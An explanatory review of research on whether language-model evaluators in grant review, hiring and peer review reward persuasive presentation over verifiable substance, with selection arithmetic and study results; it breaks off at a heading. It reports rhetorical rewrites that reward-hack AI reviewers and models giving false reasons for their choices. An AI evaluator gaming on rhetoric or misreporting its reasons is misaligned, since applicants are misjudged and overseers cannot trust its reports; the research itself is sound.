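# Do AI Evaluators Reward Persuasive Writing Over Checkable Facts? Evidence from Grants, Hiring, Admissions and Awards

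## What the question means and how it can be tested

An AI evaluator is a language model, a program of the kind behind ChatGPT, that reads a submission and returns a score, a ranking or a pass/fail recommendation. Organisations use them when many people apply and reading is slow. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) already listed university admissions among the uses of automatic essay scoring. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many organisations now screen résumés with general-purpose models that nobody has adapted to the task, though reliable figures are not public. The organisers of the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence piloted AI-generated peer reviews and concluded, in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), that this is feasible at the scale of a large conference.

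AI evaluators may reward a persuasive case over a well-supported one. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 120 conference papers, with instructions not to change the reported science. AI reviewers gave versions that put more emphasis on each paper's existing comparisons overall scores up to 0.93 points higher. This is a reason to take the concern seriously, but the stronger claim that presentation counts for more than facts needs a second kind of experiment.

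### What the evaluator sees

An evaluator normally receives the submission, a set of criteria and a scale. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers receive an anonymised research paper and instructions adapted from those of major AI conferences. They return a list of strengths and weaknesses, suggestions, marks from 1 to 4 for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity, a mark from 1 to 5 for their own confidence, and an overall rating from 1 to 10. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), the model receives a résumé and a rubric for the occupation and returns a single score, which the researchers use to compare candidates. In other designs, the model sees two submissions at once and is asked to choose the better one. Castleman and colleagues also let it decline to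 choose.

The evaluator rarely sees anything the applicant did not write, such as a transcript from the registrar, and it cannot telephone a referee. This is partly for convenience and partly a matter of policy, since blind review removes the names that would make outside checks easy. A model with web search could look up a patent number or a charity's registration, but it would have more trouble finding out whether a budget will cover the work.

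### Substance and presentation

Verifiable substance means the claims in a submission that someone could check against evidence outside it, such as a qualification, a budget, a result or a named partner. A false claim, such as an invented degree, still counts as verifiable substance, but catching it is a fraud problem, separate from the question of how persuasively people tell true things. Presentation means everything about a submission that can change while its facts stay the same, including wording, order, emphasis, tone and expressed confidence. A content-preserving rewrite changes a text's presentation and is meant to keep its facts.

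People often use "presentation" to mean four different things, which can have different effects. For example, a charity's grant application might contain the sentence "Forty pupils at two schools joined the programme, and 31 finished it."

- Word-level polish changes vocabulary and sentence structure: "Of the forty pupils who enrolled across two schools, 31 completed the programme."
- Confident framing changes how firmly the writer stands behind a point. "These figures show that pupils stay with the programme" is firmer than "these figures may suggest that pupils tend to stay". Linguists call the softening words hedges and the strengthening ones boosters.
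- Emotional appeal works on the reader's feelings: "Thirty-one children came back, week after week, and finished what they had started."
- AI-written style depends on where the text came from. A person and a model could each write any of the sentences above. It needs separate study because of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text it wrote above equivalent text by people or other models.

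An experimenter who asks a model to "make this more persuasive" changes several of these at once, so nobody can tell which one affected the score. Careful experimenters change one at a time. For example, Macharla Vasu and colleagues vary language proficiency but keep even the plainer version grammatical and publishable, so that typing errors cannot explain a lower score. Li and colleagues divide scientific rhetoric into six dimensions, including the boldness of novelty claims, the emphasis on reported comparisons, and sentence complexity.

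Confidence is hard to separate from substance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat hedges and boosters as presentation, provided the scope of the claim and the evidence for it stay the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats removing a hedge as a change of substance, because its evaluators have to decide whether a claim overreaches its evidence, and dropping "may" changes the right answer. Both choices are defensible, because what counts as presentation depends on the criterion. A change of tone is highly relevant when evaluators are judging tone, but irrelevant when they are judging whether a claim fits its evidence. If a rewrite makes a claim firmer than its evidence allows, a good evaluator should lower the score, so even an unchanged score is too generous.

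### When presentation deserves credit

Good writing is a qualification for some jobs, such as press officer. Castleman and colleagues allow for this by classifying attributes as relevant or irrelevant separately for each job. Clear writing also helps an evaluator find the facts. If a proposal puts its sample size in an appendix, the evaluator may miss it and give a lower score than a clearer version would get. The difference in scores then reflects the missed information.

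Li and colleagues accept that clarity is a legitimate consideration, and ask whether presentation choices that leave the content unchanged alter judgments about merit. Scoring clarity and soundness separately makes this question testable. If a rewrite raises the clarity score, the increase is probably deserved. But if the soundness score rises when the experiments are unchanged and the rewrite has not revealed a fact that was hard to find before, presentation has influenced a judgment it should not affect.

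A harder version of the objection is that polish is itself evidence, because people who write carefully may also work carefully. Li and colleagues note that stronger papers often do have more polished and confident presentation, so an evaluator that cannot check the facts might reasonably take polish as a hint. But the hint is useful only as long as polish goes with careful work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel case. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Rewriting tools make polish less reliable in the same way, because an applicant can now have fluent prose without the careful work that used to accompany it. The objection is therefore much weaker than it was when fluent prose was hard to produce.

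### Two tests

This question is hard to answer with real submissions because the stronger ones also tend to be better written. Researchers instead create matched versions of the same submission, in one of two ways.

Researchers can change the presentation while holding the facts fixed, in which case a sound evaluator's judgment of merit should not change. They can also hold the presentation fixed and change the facts, by deleting a qualification, weakening a result or inserting a planted flaw, which is a defect added to see whether the evaluator notices. The score should then move in the right direction. Castleman and colleagues use terms from psychological testing for these two requirements. An evaluator has discriminant validity if irrelevant differences don't affect the decision, and criterion validity if relevant differences do.

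Both tests depend on careful construction. For the first, Chen and Xiao automatically check every rewritten résumé and discard any version that drops a required fact or adds an unsupported skill. Such checks matter because rewriting models add claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues found theirs padding sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something the evidence never stated. For the second test, the experimenter needs pairs whose right order is beyond dispute. Castleman and colleagues create them by giving one candidate everything relevant that the other has, plus something more. This avoids arguments about whether a degree is worth more than three years' experience, but it leaves out most of the hard choices in real hiring.

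Neither test is informative alone, because a useless evaluator can pass either one perfectly. Chen, Chen and colleagues define S as the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and R as the probability that it changes after an edit that should. An evaluator that gives every submission a seven has S = 1 and R = 0. One that changes its verdict after any edit reacts to every planted flaw, so it has R = 1, but S = 0. Every combination in between is possible, so a high value of one does not limit the other.

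The claim that presentation outweighs substance is harder still to test because it compares two effects. Suppose a confident rewrite raises a proposal's score by half a point. If a second successful trial would have raised it by two points, presentation matters, but less than substance. Presentation matters more if the trial would have added only a tenth of a point. An experimenter therefore needs to measure both effects with the same evaluator on the same scale. The most direct design is to pair stronger facts with plainer writing and weaker facts with better writing, then compare the scores. Even this result holds only for the differences in writing and facts that the experimenter chose. Testing a light edit against a missing degree would be an uneven comparison, as would testing a complete rewrite against one extra year of experience.

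Three measures recur in the evidence.

- Validity, in the résumé studies, is the share of pairs in which the candidate built to be stronger gets the higher score. In Chen and Xiao's version a tie counts as a failure.
- The flip rate is the share of pairwise decisions that change when only presentation changes. It measures instability and not error, since a flip can also correct a decision that was wrong to begin with.
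- A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two evaluators, or two runs of one evaluator, order the same submissions. One common form, Kendall's tau, takes the pairs ordered the same way, subtracts those ordered oppositely and divides by the total. Four applicants make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours leaves five agreements and one disagreement, and tau is 4/6, or about 0.67.

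Language models can also give the same text a different score when they evaluate it again. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measure this variation for each model. Without such a baseline, a flip could be due to chance.

### How much presentation costs a selection process

One sensible way to put the two effects on a common scale is to compare how much real applicants differ in each, since those differences are what matter in selection. Suppose an evaluator's score is V + P, where V is the applicant's substance and P is what presentation adds. Suppose also that V and P are independent across applicants and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σV and σP.

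Scores then have a standard deviation of √(σV² + σP²). The best of n scores is on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It equals n∫xφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹dx, where φ is the density and Φ is the cumulative distribution function. This is half the formula for the expected range in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). For 100 applicants, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives m(100) as 2.51.

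Only part of a high score is substance. Under these assumptions the expected share is σV²/(σV² + σP²), a result that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives for a true value measured with added noise. Multiplying the winner's expected score by that share gives the winner's expected substance:

σV² / √(σV² + σP²) × m(n)

With 100 applicants and equal spreads, this comes to 2.51/√2, or about 1.77 standard deviations of substance. If only substance counted, the winner would have 2.51. The difference is roughly that between the best applicant and the fourth best.

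| Spread of presentation, relative to substance | Correlation of score with substance | Winner's expected substance | Winner's expected presentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.51 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

(100 applicants; substance and presentation each in their own standard deviations.)

The correlations follow from a formula in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), and multiplying them by 2.51 gives the winner's expected substance. With equal spreads, the proportional loss is 29 per cent regardless of the number of applicants, and whether the process picks one winner or the top ten. The absolute loss grows with the number of applicants, from 0.45 standard deviations among 10 to 0.73 among 100.

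Picking the single best applicant is far harder than picking a good one. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports simulations in which the score must correlate with substance at about 0.91 for the top scorer among 100 to be the best applicant half the time. In this model, a correlation that high requires presentation to vary less than half as much as substance.

An administrator who knows that presentation affects scores could shrink every score towards the average, but the order of applicants would not change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that correcting an estimate for noise adds no new information to choose with. To choose better, the administrator needs information that separates V from P, such as an outside check on the facts.

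These results depend on assumptions that don't hold in real contests. The most doubtful is that substance and presentation are independent. If they correlate at 0.3, with equal spreads, the winner's expected substance is 2.02 instead of 1.77. If they correlate at -0.3, perhaps because people with thin records work harder on their prose, it is 1.48. The model also adds the same amount for good presentation whether the substance is strong or weak, and it counts an evaluator's random variation as part of P.

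The assumption of a normal curve matters most at the extremes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in true value. A ten-point scale gives some protection because it caps the score any one submission can receive.

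The arithmetic also shows that P distorts the ranking only when it varies between applicants. If an evaluator added two points to every polished application and every applicant polished, the ranking would not change. The distortion is largest when only some applicants have the skill, money or software to polish their applications.

### Why agreement with human scores does not settle it

The usual check on an AI evaluator is to compare its output with human judgments. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists agreement rates and rank correlation among the standard measures. These measures have some uses, but they cannot show whether an evaluator is responding to substance or to presentation.

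Suppose an expert panel's scores equal V + P, where V and P have equal spreads, so the experts respond to good writing as much as to good facts. One program scores only V, and another scores only P. Both correlate with the panel at 0.71, so this correlation can't distinguish them. Yet the first program's winners average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean in substance, while the second's are only average.

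Castleman and colleagues reject human ratings as a baseline for résumé screening on similar grounds, since human recruiters also make invalid and biased decisions. Agreement among the experts does not help much either. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns against inferring validity from reliability, because several people can apply the same rule consistently and still measure the wrong thing.

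People in these experiments can answer a narrow question with more confidence than they can score a whole proposal. In the study by Chen, Chen and colleagues, three annotators saw pairs of sentences without knowing which one the researchers had edited, and judged only whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported. They had the information they needed to make that judgment, and their answers determined which edits should change an evaluator's verdict.

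## Grant review: planted flaws and agreement with expert reviewers

James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy at University College London, and a co-researcher, Rees, analysed data from 12 research funders and found that applications rose by 57 per cent between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025. *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, in Times Higher Education, reported the finding. AI tools make proposals quicker to write, but Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that tighter finances also push researchers to compete harder for certain grants.

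Grant proposals are a useful test case because an evaluator can check much of their verifiable content using only the document. It can compare the budget with the work plan, the timetable with the limits in the funding call, and the planned methods with the skills of the named team.

### Six proposals with planted flaws

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested whether AI evaluators notice flaws planted in grant proposals. They used six real computer science proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the councils within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Two had won funding, one had failed and three were awaiting a decision. Funders and universities guard proposals closely, so the researchers damaged these six in 42 ways to get many test cases from a few documents.

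Before choosing the flaws, the researchers asked four experienced EPSRC reviewers to score sections of the proposals and mark their strengths and weaknesses. The reviewers complained about unexplained acronyms, claims of timeliness without evidence, and parts of a proposal that did not support one another. The researchers then designed flaws in six areas: funding, timeline, team competence, fit to the call ("alignment"), clarity and impact.

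GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, wrote all the reviews. It runs on a single graphics processor with no outside connection, so funders that cannot send confidential proposals to a technology company can still use it. The model scored each proposal from 1 to 6 and wrote comments, in one of three set-ups.

- In the single-pass baseline, it received the whole proposal, the funding call and UKRI's guidance at once, often more than 30,000 tokens (word pieces) of text.
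- In section-by-section review, it assessed four groups of sections separately: vision and approach, team, resources, and ethics. Most groups also included background such as the summary or the references.
- In the "council of personas", it wrote five reviews in different roles, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. It then ranked the reviews blind and combined them in the role of a chair.

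Three other language models judged whether each review had found the flaw. Each model received the review, a description of the flaw and the exact changes to the text, then returned a verdict of correct, partial or incorrect, and the majority verdict counted. A review received full credit only if it criticised the flaw or an obvious consequence of it, and complaints that would fit any proposal received no credit. A person also judged 50 of the cases. Two of the models agreed with that person every time, and the third agreed less often, with a kappa of 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

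Overall, the reviews detected 21.2 per cent of the flaws. Section-by-section review did best, with an average detection score of 0.29, against 0.17 for both the single pass and the council. At the medium reasoning setting, the council used about eight times as many tokens as the single pass.

| Axis | Example of a planted flaw | Single pass | By section | Council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
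| Alignment | A new cross-disciplinary requirement in the call | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Funding | Staff time of 1% of a post instead of 40%, at the same cost | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Timeline | A project longer than the call allows | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Impact | Irrelevant stakeholders in place of the real ones | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Team competence | A key team member missing | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
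| Clarity | Acronyms without explanations | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

(Detection scores calculated from the verdict counts in Thorne and colleagues, with a partial detection worth half.)

Across all three set-ups, the detection rate ranged from 0.41 for alignment flaws to 0.06 for clarity flaws. The rate for team competence flaws was about 0.10. When a proposal lost a key person or its evidence of a necessary skill, roughly nine in ten reviews did not identify the flaw.

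The alignment figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers created those flaws by changing the funding call and left the proposals unchanged. The easiest flaws to detect, at 0.70, were cross-cutting themes they had added to the call. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from its training data what such calls usually contain, so unusual conditions stand out. A simpler explanation is that a funding call lists requirements, and the model only has to notice that the proposal does not address one of them. A missing team member is harder to spot because nothing in the document shows that someone is missing.

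This also makes the 21.2 per cent hard to interpret. A reader who never saw the original proposal has little reason to notice that a sentence about the lead researcher's experience with distributed training has been deleted. Thorne and colleagues did not ask human experts to review the damaged proposals, so we can't say whether people would have found more of the flaws.

They also don't report how often reviews of the undamaged proposals made the same criticisms. That comparison matters most for section-by-section review, which gave scores about 1.2 points lower than the other set-ups. A harsher reviewer will catch more flaws partly by chance, although the rule against crediting generic complaints should limit this.

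### Missed flaws and rewarded polish

An evaluator can miss a defect without rewarding good prose, and Thorne and colleagues did not test whether a more persuasive rewrite would raise a proposal's score.

If anything, the clarity results suggest no strong preference for polished writing. The reviews contained no criticism of the missing text when the researchers removed explanations of acronyms, or connecting phrases such as "to bridge the gap". Reviews from a model that put great weight on smooth writing might have included some. This evidence is weak because a model can lower a score without giving the reason in its comments. Thorne and colleagues define a measure of how far the score falls after a flaw is added, but they publish no results for it.

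The clarity axis also includes changes that remove facts a reviewer could have checked. One replaces "1,250 participants across 15 different countries" with "many participants across several countries", and another deletes the description of a method. The researchers think the model fills such gaps from context instead of flagging them. An applicant might therefore gain by leaving out a weak detail, which takes no writing skill.

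The scores were also noisy. The researchers measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between documents rather than from repeated reviews of the same one. It was 0.50 for section-by-section review, 0.14 for the single pass and 0.11 for the council. In the single pass, repeated scores for one document had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on the six-point scale, compared with less than 0.4 for real differences between documents.

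Averaging repeated reviews reduces this noise. If their errors are independent, the average of about six single-pass reviews would be as reliable as one section-by-section review. But the six reviews would use about three times as many tokens, since section-by-section review used only about twice as many as a single pass.

The researchers also compared the model's comments with the original expert reviews of two proposals. The comments contradicted the experts in only about 2 per cent of claims, but focused on different things. The model made specific points about data protection law, data governance and environmental sustainability, while the human reviewers usually just confirmed that the ethical side was adequate. The experts who rated the comments tended to agree more with the model's praise than with its criticisms.

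So this evaluator leans towards compliance, even though it misses most planted defects. Checking for compliance has its own drawbacks. The opinion essay *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One works on a language with few speakers and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner. The other works on English and already has data and preliminary results. More of the English project can be verified, partly because English has already been studied so much. An evaluator that rewarded only what it could verify would keep favouring projects like this one.

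Thorne and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. The six proposals and the experts who rated the comments came from one institution, and all the reviews came from one model family. Each expert saw only single sections, so none could judge whether a whole proposal was coherent. Some of the flaws are more artificial than the mistakes applicants make, so the researchers treat the detection rates as upper bounds. GPT-OSS-20B is also a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might well find more flaws.

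### How closely the scores follow those of experts

Six proposals are too few to show whether an AI evaluator can sort real applications. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used 2,267 applications from four 2023 calls, two by EPSRC and two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). UKRI let the researchers work only inside a secure system cut off from the internet, so they used six open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with slightly different prompts, and the researchers averaged the scores.

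Each application had scores from outside reviewers, who usually assess one proposal at a time. Those that did well also had preliminary scores from members of the funding panel, who assess many proposals and see the reviewers' scores and comments first. Gemma's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' averages and 0.17 with the panel's. If a funder used Gemma to choose the better of two proposals, its choice would match the human average between 57 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

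These figures look poor until one sees how little the experts agree with one another.

| Call | Gemma with one reviewer | Reviewers with each other | Gemma with one panellist | Panellists with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPSRC 1 (524 applications) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 (709) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 (282) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 (752) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
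| Average | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma agreed with individual reviewers almost as well as they agreed with each other. It did much worse with panellists. Panellists probably agree with each other partly because they read the same reviewers' reports, which Gemma did not have.

A standard correction for noisy measurement assumes that each reviewer's score is a shared expert opinion plus independent error. Under that assumption, two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24 each correlate with the shared opinion at √0.24, or about 0.49. Gemma's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.186 before rounding, so its correlation with the shared opinion would be 0.186/0.49, or about 0.38. That is roughly three-quarters of a single reviewer's correlation. However, the shared opinion may partly reflect a liking for good prose.

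Gemma also worked without most of the checkable material. UKRI supplied only the vision and approach sections of each application, so the model had no budget, data management plan or team section, although its instructions still listed those criteria. Thelwall and colleagues reasonably regard their correlations as conservative for this reason. Even so, Gemma came strikingly close to a single reviewer's level of agreement using the narrative alone. Perhaps reviewers' opinions depend heavily on the narrative, or perhaps applicants with a good narrative also tend to have a good team and a sensible budget. The study can't separate these explanations.

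The scores are much less useful than the ranking they produce. On the first EPSRC call, reviewers' average scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. A fixed pass mark of 4 on Gemma's scores would have excluded hardly anyone.

### Title and summary against full text

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, came closer to finding out which parts of a proposal affect its score. They used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are available because Swedish law makes official documents public. Six open models scored each application five times from its title and summary, then again with the main text added. One model, Llama Scout, produced too few valid scores from the longer version to include.

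The models' average correlation with the expert scores was 0.22. Gemma 3 27B again did best, with 0.33 from title and summary alone, but adding the main text lowered this to 0.24. Thelwall and colleagues report that no model in the Swedish results did better with the full text. DeepSeek R1 32B fell from 0.21 to 0.12, and Qwen 3 32B stayed at 0.25. With so few applications, these drops could easily be due to chance, and Sandström and Thelwall conclude only that neither version is clearly better.

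The main text holds most of the detail about methods and the programme of work. If adding it does not bring the models' scores closer to the experts' scores, the models probably made little good use of that detail. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". The models also rated each applicant's competence from the project description alone, with personal information removed. Even these ratings usually had a weak positive correlation with the experts' ratings.

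The models may have been responding to the topic and main method, which a summary also states, rather than to good writing. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that models may recognise the topics and methods that experts in a field tend to value. A model could spot a fashionable topic even in a badly written summary. Neither scoring study tested rewrites that kept the content the same, which could separate the effect of the topic from that of the writing.

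The Swedish experts agreed with each other much more than the British reviewers did. For the 26 proposals that went to two panels, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.81). Yet these scores are a doubtful standard. In 1997 Wennerås and Wold studied the same fellowship competition and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores, a disparity that a model matching the panels perfectly would have reproduced.

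### How funders use language models

Sandström and Thelwall knew of one funder that already used language models in reviewing, the Spanish foundation la Caixa. By their account, a model scores the proposals and two human experts take a quick look at the lowest-scoring ones. The foundation rejects a proposal without full review only if the model and both experts judge it weak. This has slightly reduced the number of reviews the foundation needs. The risk is also small, because a proposal that the model wrongly scores low still gets a full review unless both experts make the same mistake.

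CRANE, a cyber-security research network funded by EPSRC, allowed AI a much larger role. In June 2026 it invited proposals for pilot projects worth up to about £580,000 in total. CRANE (2026) told applicants in the call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The document does not name the tools or give evidence of their accuracy.

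In September, Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any person read them. The promise about final rankings helped those applicants little, because a panel can rank only the proposals it receives. After academics protested, CRANE agreed to review every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

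The accuracy that Thelwall and colleagues measured allows a rough estimate of how many strong proposals this kind of triage would reject. Suppose again that Gemma's scores correlate with the shared expert opinion at 0.38, and that both follow normal distributions. A funder that rejected the lower-scoring half would then lose roughly a quarter of the proposals that rank in the top tenth by expert opinion. It would lose about one in six if a single human reviewer chose which half to reject, and half if it chose by lottery. CRANE's tool may have been more or less accurate than Gemma.

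Thelwall and colleagues think their results could support using language models to find the weakest proposals, replace one of several reviewers, or check for bias. They also suggest that a model might be an alternative where a funder currently chooses at random. But they consider the correlations too weak for models to replace experts at the final panel stage, and they warn that applicants may start writing for the model instead of experts.

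UKRI is moving more slowly than CRANE. On 10 September 2026 it announced eight changes to its grant assessment, including exploring AI-assisted assessment "supported by appropriate controls and safeguards". It will begin with a trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. The announcement contains no results, and UKRI says expert human judgement will remain central to every decision.

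UKRI has also funded outside research. It opened up data on as many as 2,000 proposals, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review*, and the scoring study by Thelwall and colleagues came out of this work. The Open University's Knowledge Media Institute, a project partner, describes a wider plan in *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. The team planned to test using models to triage proposals, act as a third reviewer, summarise other reviews, and serve as specialists that each score one criterion. The University of Sheffield's project page, *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, also lists an investigation of the effects on equality and diversity.

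Rees and Wilsdon warn of "quality compression", in which AI writing help for every applicant improves weak proposals but leaves the best where they were, making excellent ideas harder to pick out. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic of selection, in which equal polish for everyone removes a distortion from the ranking. Both can be true if AI tools also supply content, such as a plausible risk plan or a standard account of who will benefit. Weak and strong proposals then differ less in the substance they display, and reviewers have to rely on smaller factual differences.

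UKRI could test for this ability in its retrospective trial. It already holds the applications, so it could run a sample through the same model again with planted flaws and with rewrites that preserve the content. Agreement with past decisions will not show whether the model has this ability.

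## Hiring: the same qualifications in different words

A résumé is easier to experiment on than a grant proposal, because a researcher can add or remove one qualification without changing the rest. AI evaluators also already read résumés. Employers told the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that they tend to automate the early stages of recruitment, before a candidate deals with a person. According to the ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, they use the tools mainly for graduate roles and jobs that attract many applicants. The tools score and rank résumés and written applications, among other tasks.

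### Can models tell who is better qualified?

Castleman and colleagues started from 186 job descriptions. For each one, language models wrote a résumé that met the stated requirements. Weaker versions left out one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions added preferred ones. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs. Declining to choose counted as a failure on these pairs, because one candidate was always better.

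| Evaluator | One qualification apart | Two | Three | Chose the weaker candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | under 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 18% |

(Validity, averaged over résumés written by two different models. The last column is an estimate for all pairs, calculated from the error breakdown in Castleman and colleagues.)

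The better models nearly always picked the better candidate when the gap was two or three qualifications. A gap of one was harder, and is probably more common when many good people apply for one job. In most errors, though, the model chose neither candidate. GPT-5 failed to pick the better candidate in about 13 per cent of the closest pairs but hardly ever picked the worse one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was the exception to this pattern.

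These figures probably overstate the models' performance a little. Adding a qualification makes a résumé longer, so a model that tended to choose longer résumés would do well on this test. When the researchers repeated it with real résumés from a Reddit forum, validity fell by 0.09 on average.

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) ran a cruder test and found bigger failures. Webster wrote three fictitious résumés, each aimed at a different job, and three experienced recruiters gave them average scores of 76, 55 and 33 out of 100. Thirteen free variants of eight AI platforms also gave the three applications different scores. Webster then submitted each résumé for the other two jobs. For a human resources post, ChatGPT's fast version gave the human resources manager 83, a call-centre manager 61 and a finance manager 24, while Grok's fast version gave them 92, 92 and 89.

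Webster also sent in two résumés from people who had only worked in the service industry, both applying to be a finance director. One was polished and professional, while the other was full of financial terms used absurdly. For example, it claimed that the applicant had overheard conversations about working capital. Grok's fast version gave the polished résumé 15 and the absurd one 92, and the slow version of Mistral's LeChat gave them 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores.

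So even the two evaluators that were easiest to fool didn't reward good writing alone. They rewarded the vocabulary of the job, which looks like evidence of experience to a system that doesn't check how the words are used. This weakness is different from a preference for polished writing, and the difference matters for interpreting tests in which a model rewrites a résumé to match a job advertisement. Webster's sample was tiny, with three résumés in the main test and each version submitted three times, but a gap of nearly 80 points is too large to attribute to noise.

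### Restyling both candidates

Chen and Xiao kept the qualifications fixed and changed how they appeared on the page. They used O*NET, a database of occupations and the skills they require, to create 102 fictitious candidates for 17 occupations. Each occupation had two qualified candidates, two borderline ones and two underqualified ones. Every candidate's record became five résumés:

- an original version with bullet points
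- a wordier version that repeated the same facts
- a version that turned the bullet points into paragraphs
- an AI-polished version with a smoother tone
- a version with the kind of disorder that appears when software extracts text from a badly formatted file

The automatic fact check rejected five of the 510 résumés. Models scored the other 505, and the researchers compared every pair of candidates for the same occupation.

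The best evaluator, Llama 3.1 8B, had a validity of 0.781, but 29.6 per cent of its decisions changed when both candidates' résumés switched from the original format to one of the other four. This flip rate was 41.4 per cent for Mistral 7B, which had a validity of 0.644, and between 28 and 46 per cent for all the language models in the main results. A traditional keyword-matching formula had a flip rate of only 4 per cent, but it identified the stronger candidate less than half the time.

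The experiment can't show that polish beats qualifications, because a polished résumé never competed with a plain one. Both candidates in a pair always received the same treatment, so a flip means only that the same restyling moved their scores by different amounts.

Some flips also require only a tiny change in score. Of the 255 pairs of candidates, 51 were equally qualified, so the right answer for them was a tie. The smallest change in either score can break that tie or reverse a tiny lead, and both count as flips. If every equally qualified pair flipped under all four restylings, those pairs would account for about 204 of Llama's 296 flips, leaving 92 in the remaining 800 or so comparisons. If none of them flipped, all 296 flips would be in the remaining comparisons. So Llama changed its decision between candidates whose qualifications differed at least 12 per cent of the time and at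 most 37 per cent. The instability is real, but the headline figure does not separate these flips from those between equally qualified candidates.

Chen and Xiao don't report how often a model's decisions change when it scores the same résumés twice. They break down the changes by type of edit for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Scrambled layout changed 47 per cent of its decisions, AI polish 40 per cent, paragraphs 38 per cent and wordiness 25 per cent. Since scrambled layout changed more decisions than polish did, the model is probably just inconsistent rather than biased towards good prose.

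The models were also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The best of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was one of the weakest in the test by Castleman and colleagues. Their results for equally qualified candidates suggest that larger models are much steadier. The researchers reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications, and gave each copy a name or an award that suggested the candidate's race and gender. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 correctly declined to choose in 98 per cent of these pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 95 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 18 per cent. When models did choose, they sometimes gave false reasons, such as saying that one résumé was better formatted when both were formatted in much the same way.

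A model could get a high score here by calling every pair a tie. Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose in 96 per cent of the equal pairs, but also in 26 per cent of the software engineering pairs where one candidate was better. GPT-5 made that mistake in only 4 per cent. Even the stronger models do not ignore irrelevant differences everywhere. GPT-5's rate of correct ties fell to 84 per cent for nursing jobs, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 82 per cent on real résumés.

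### Hedged and confident answers

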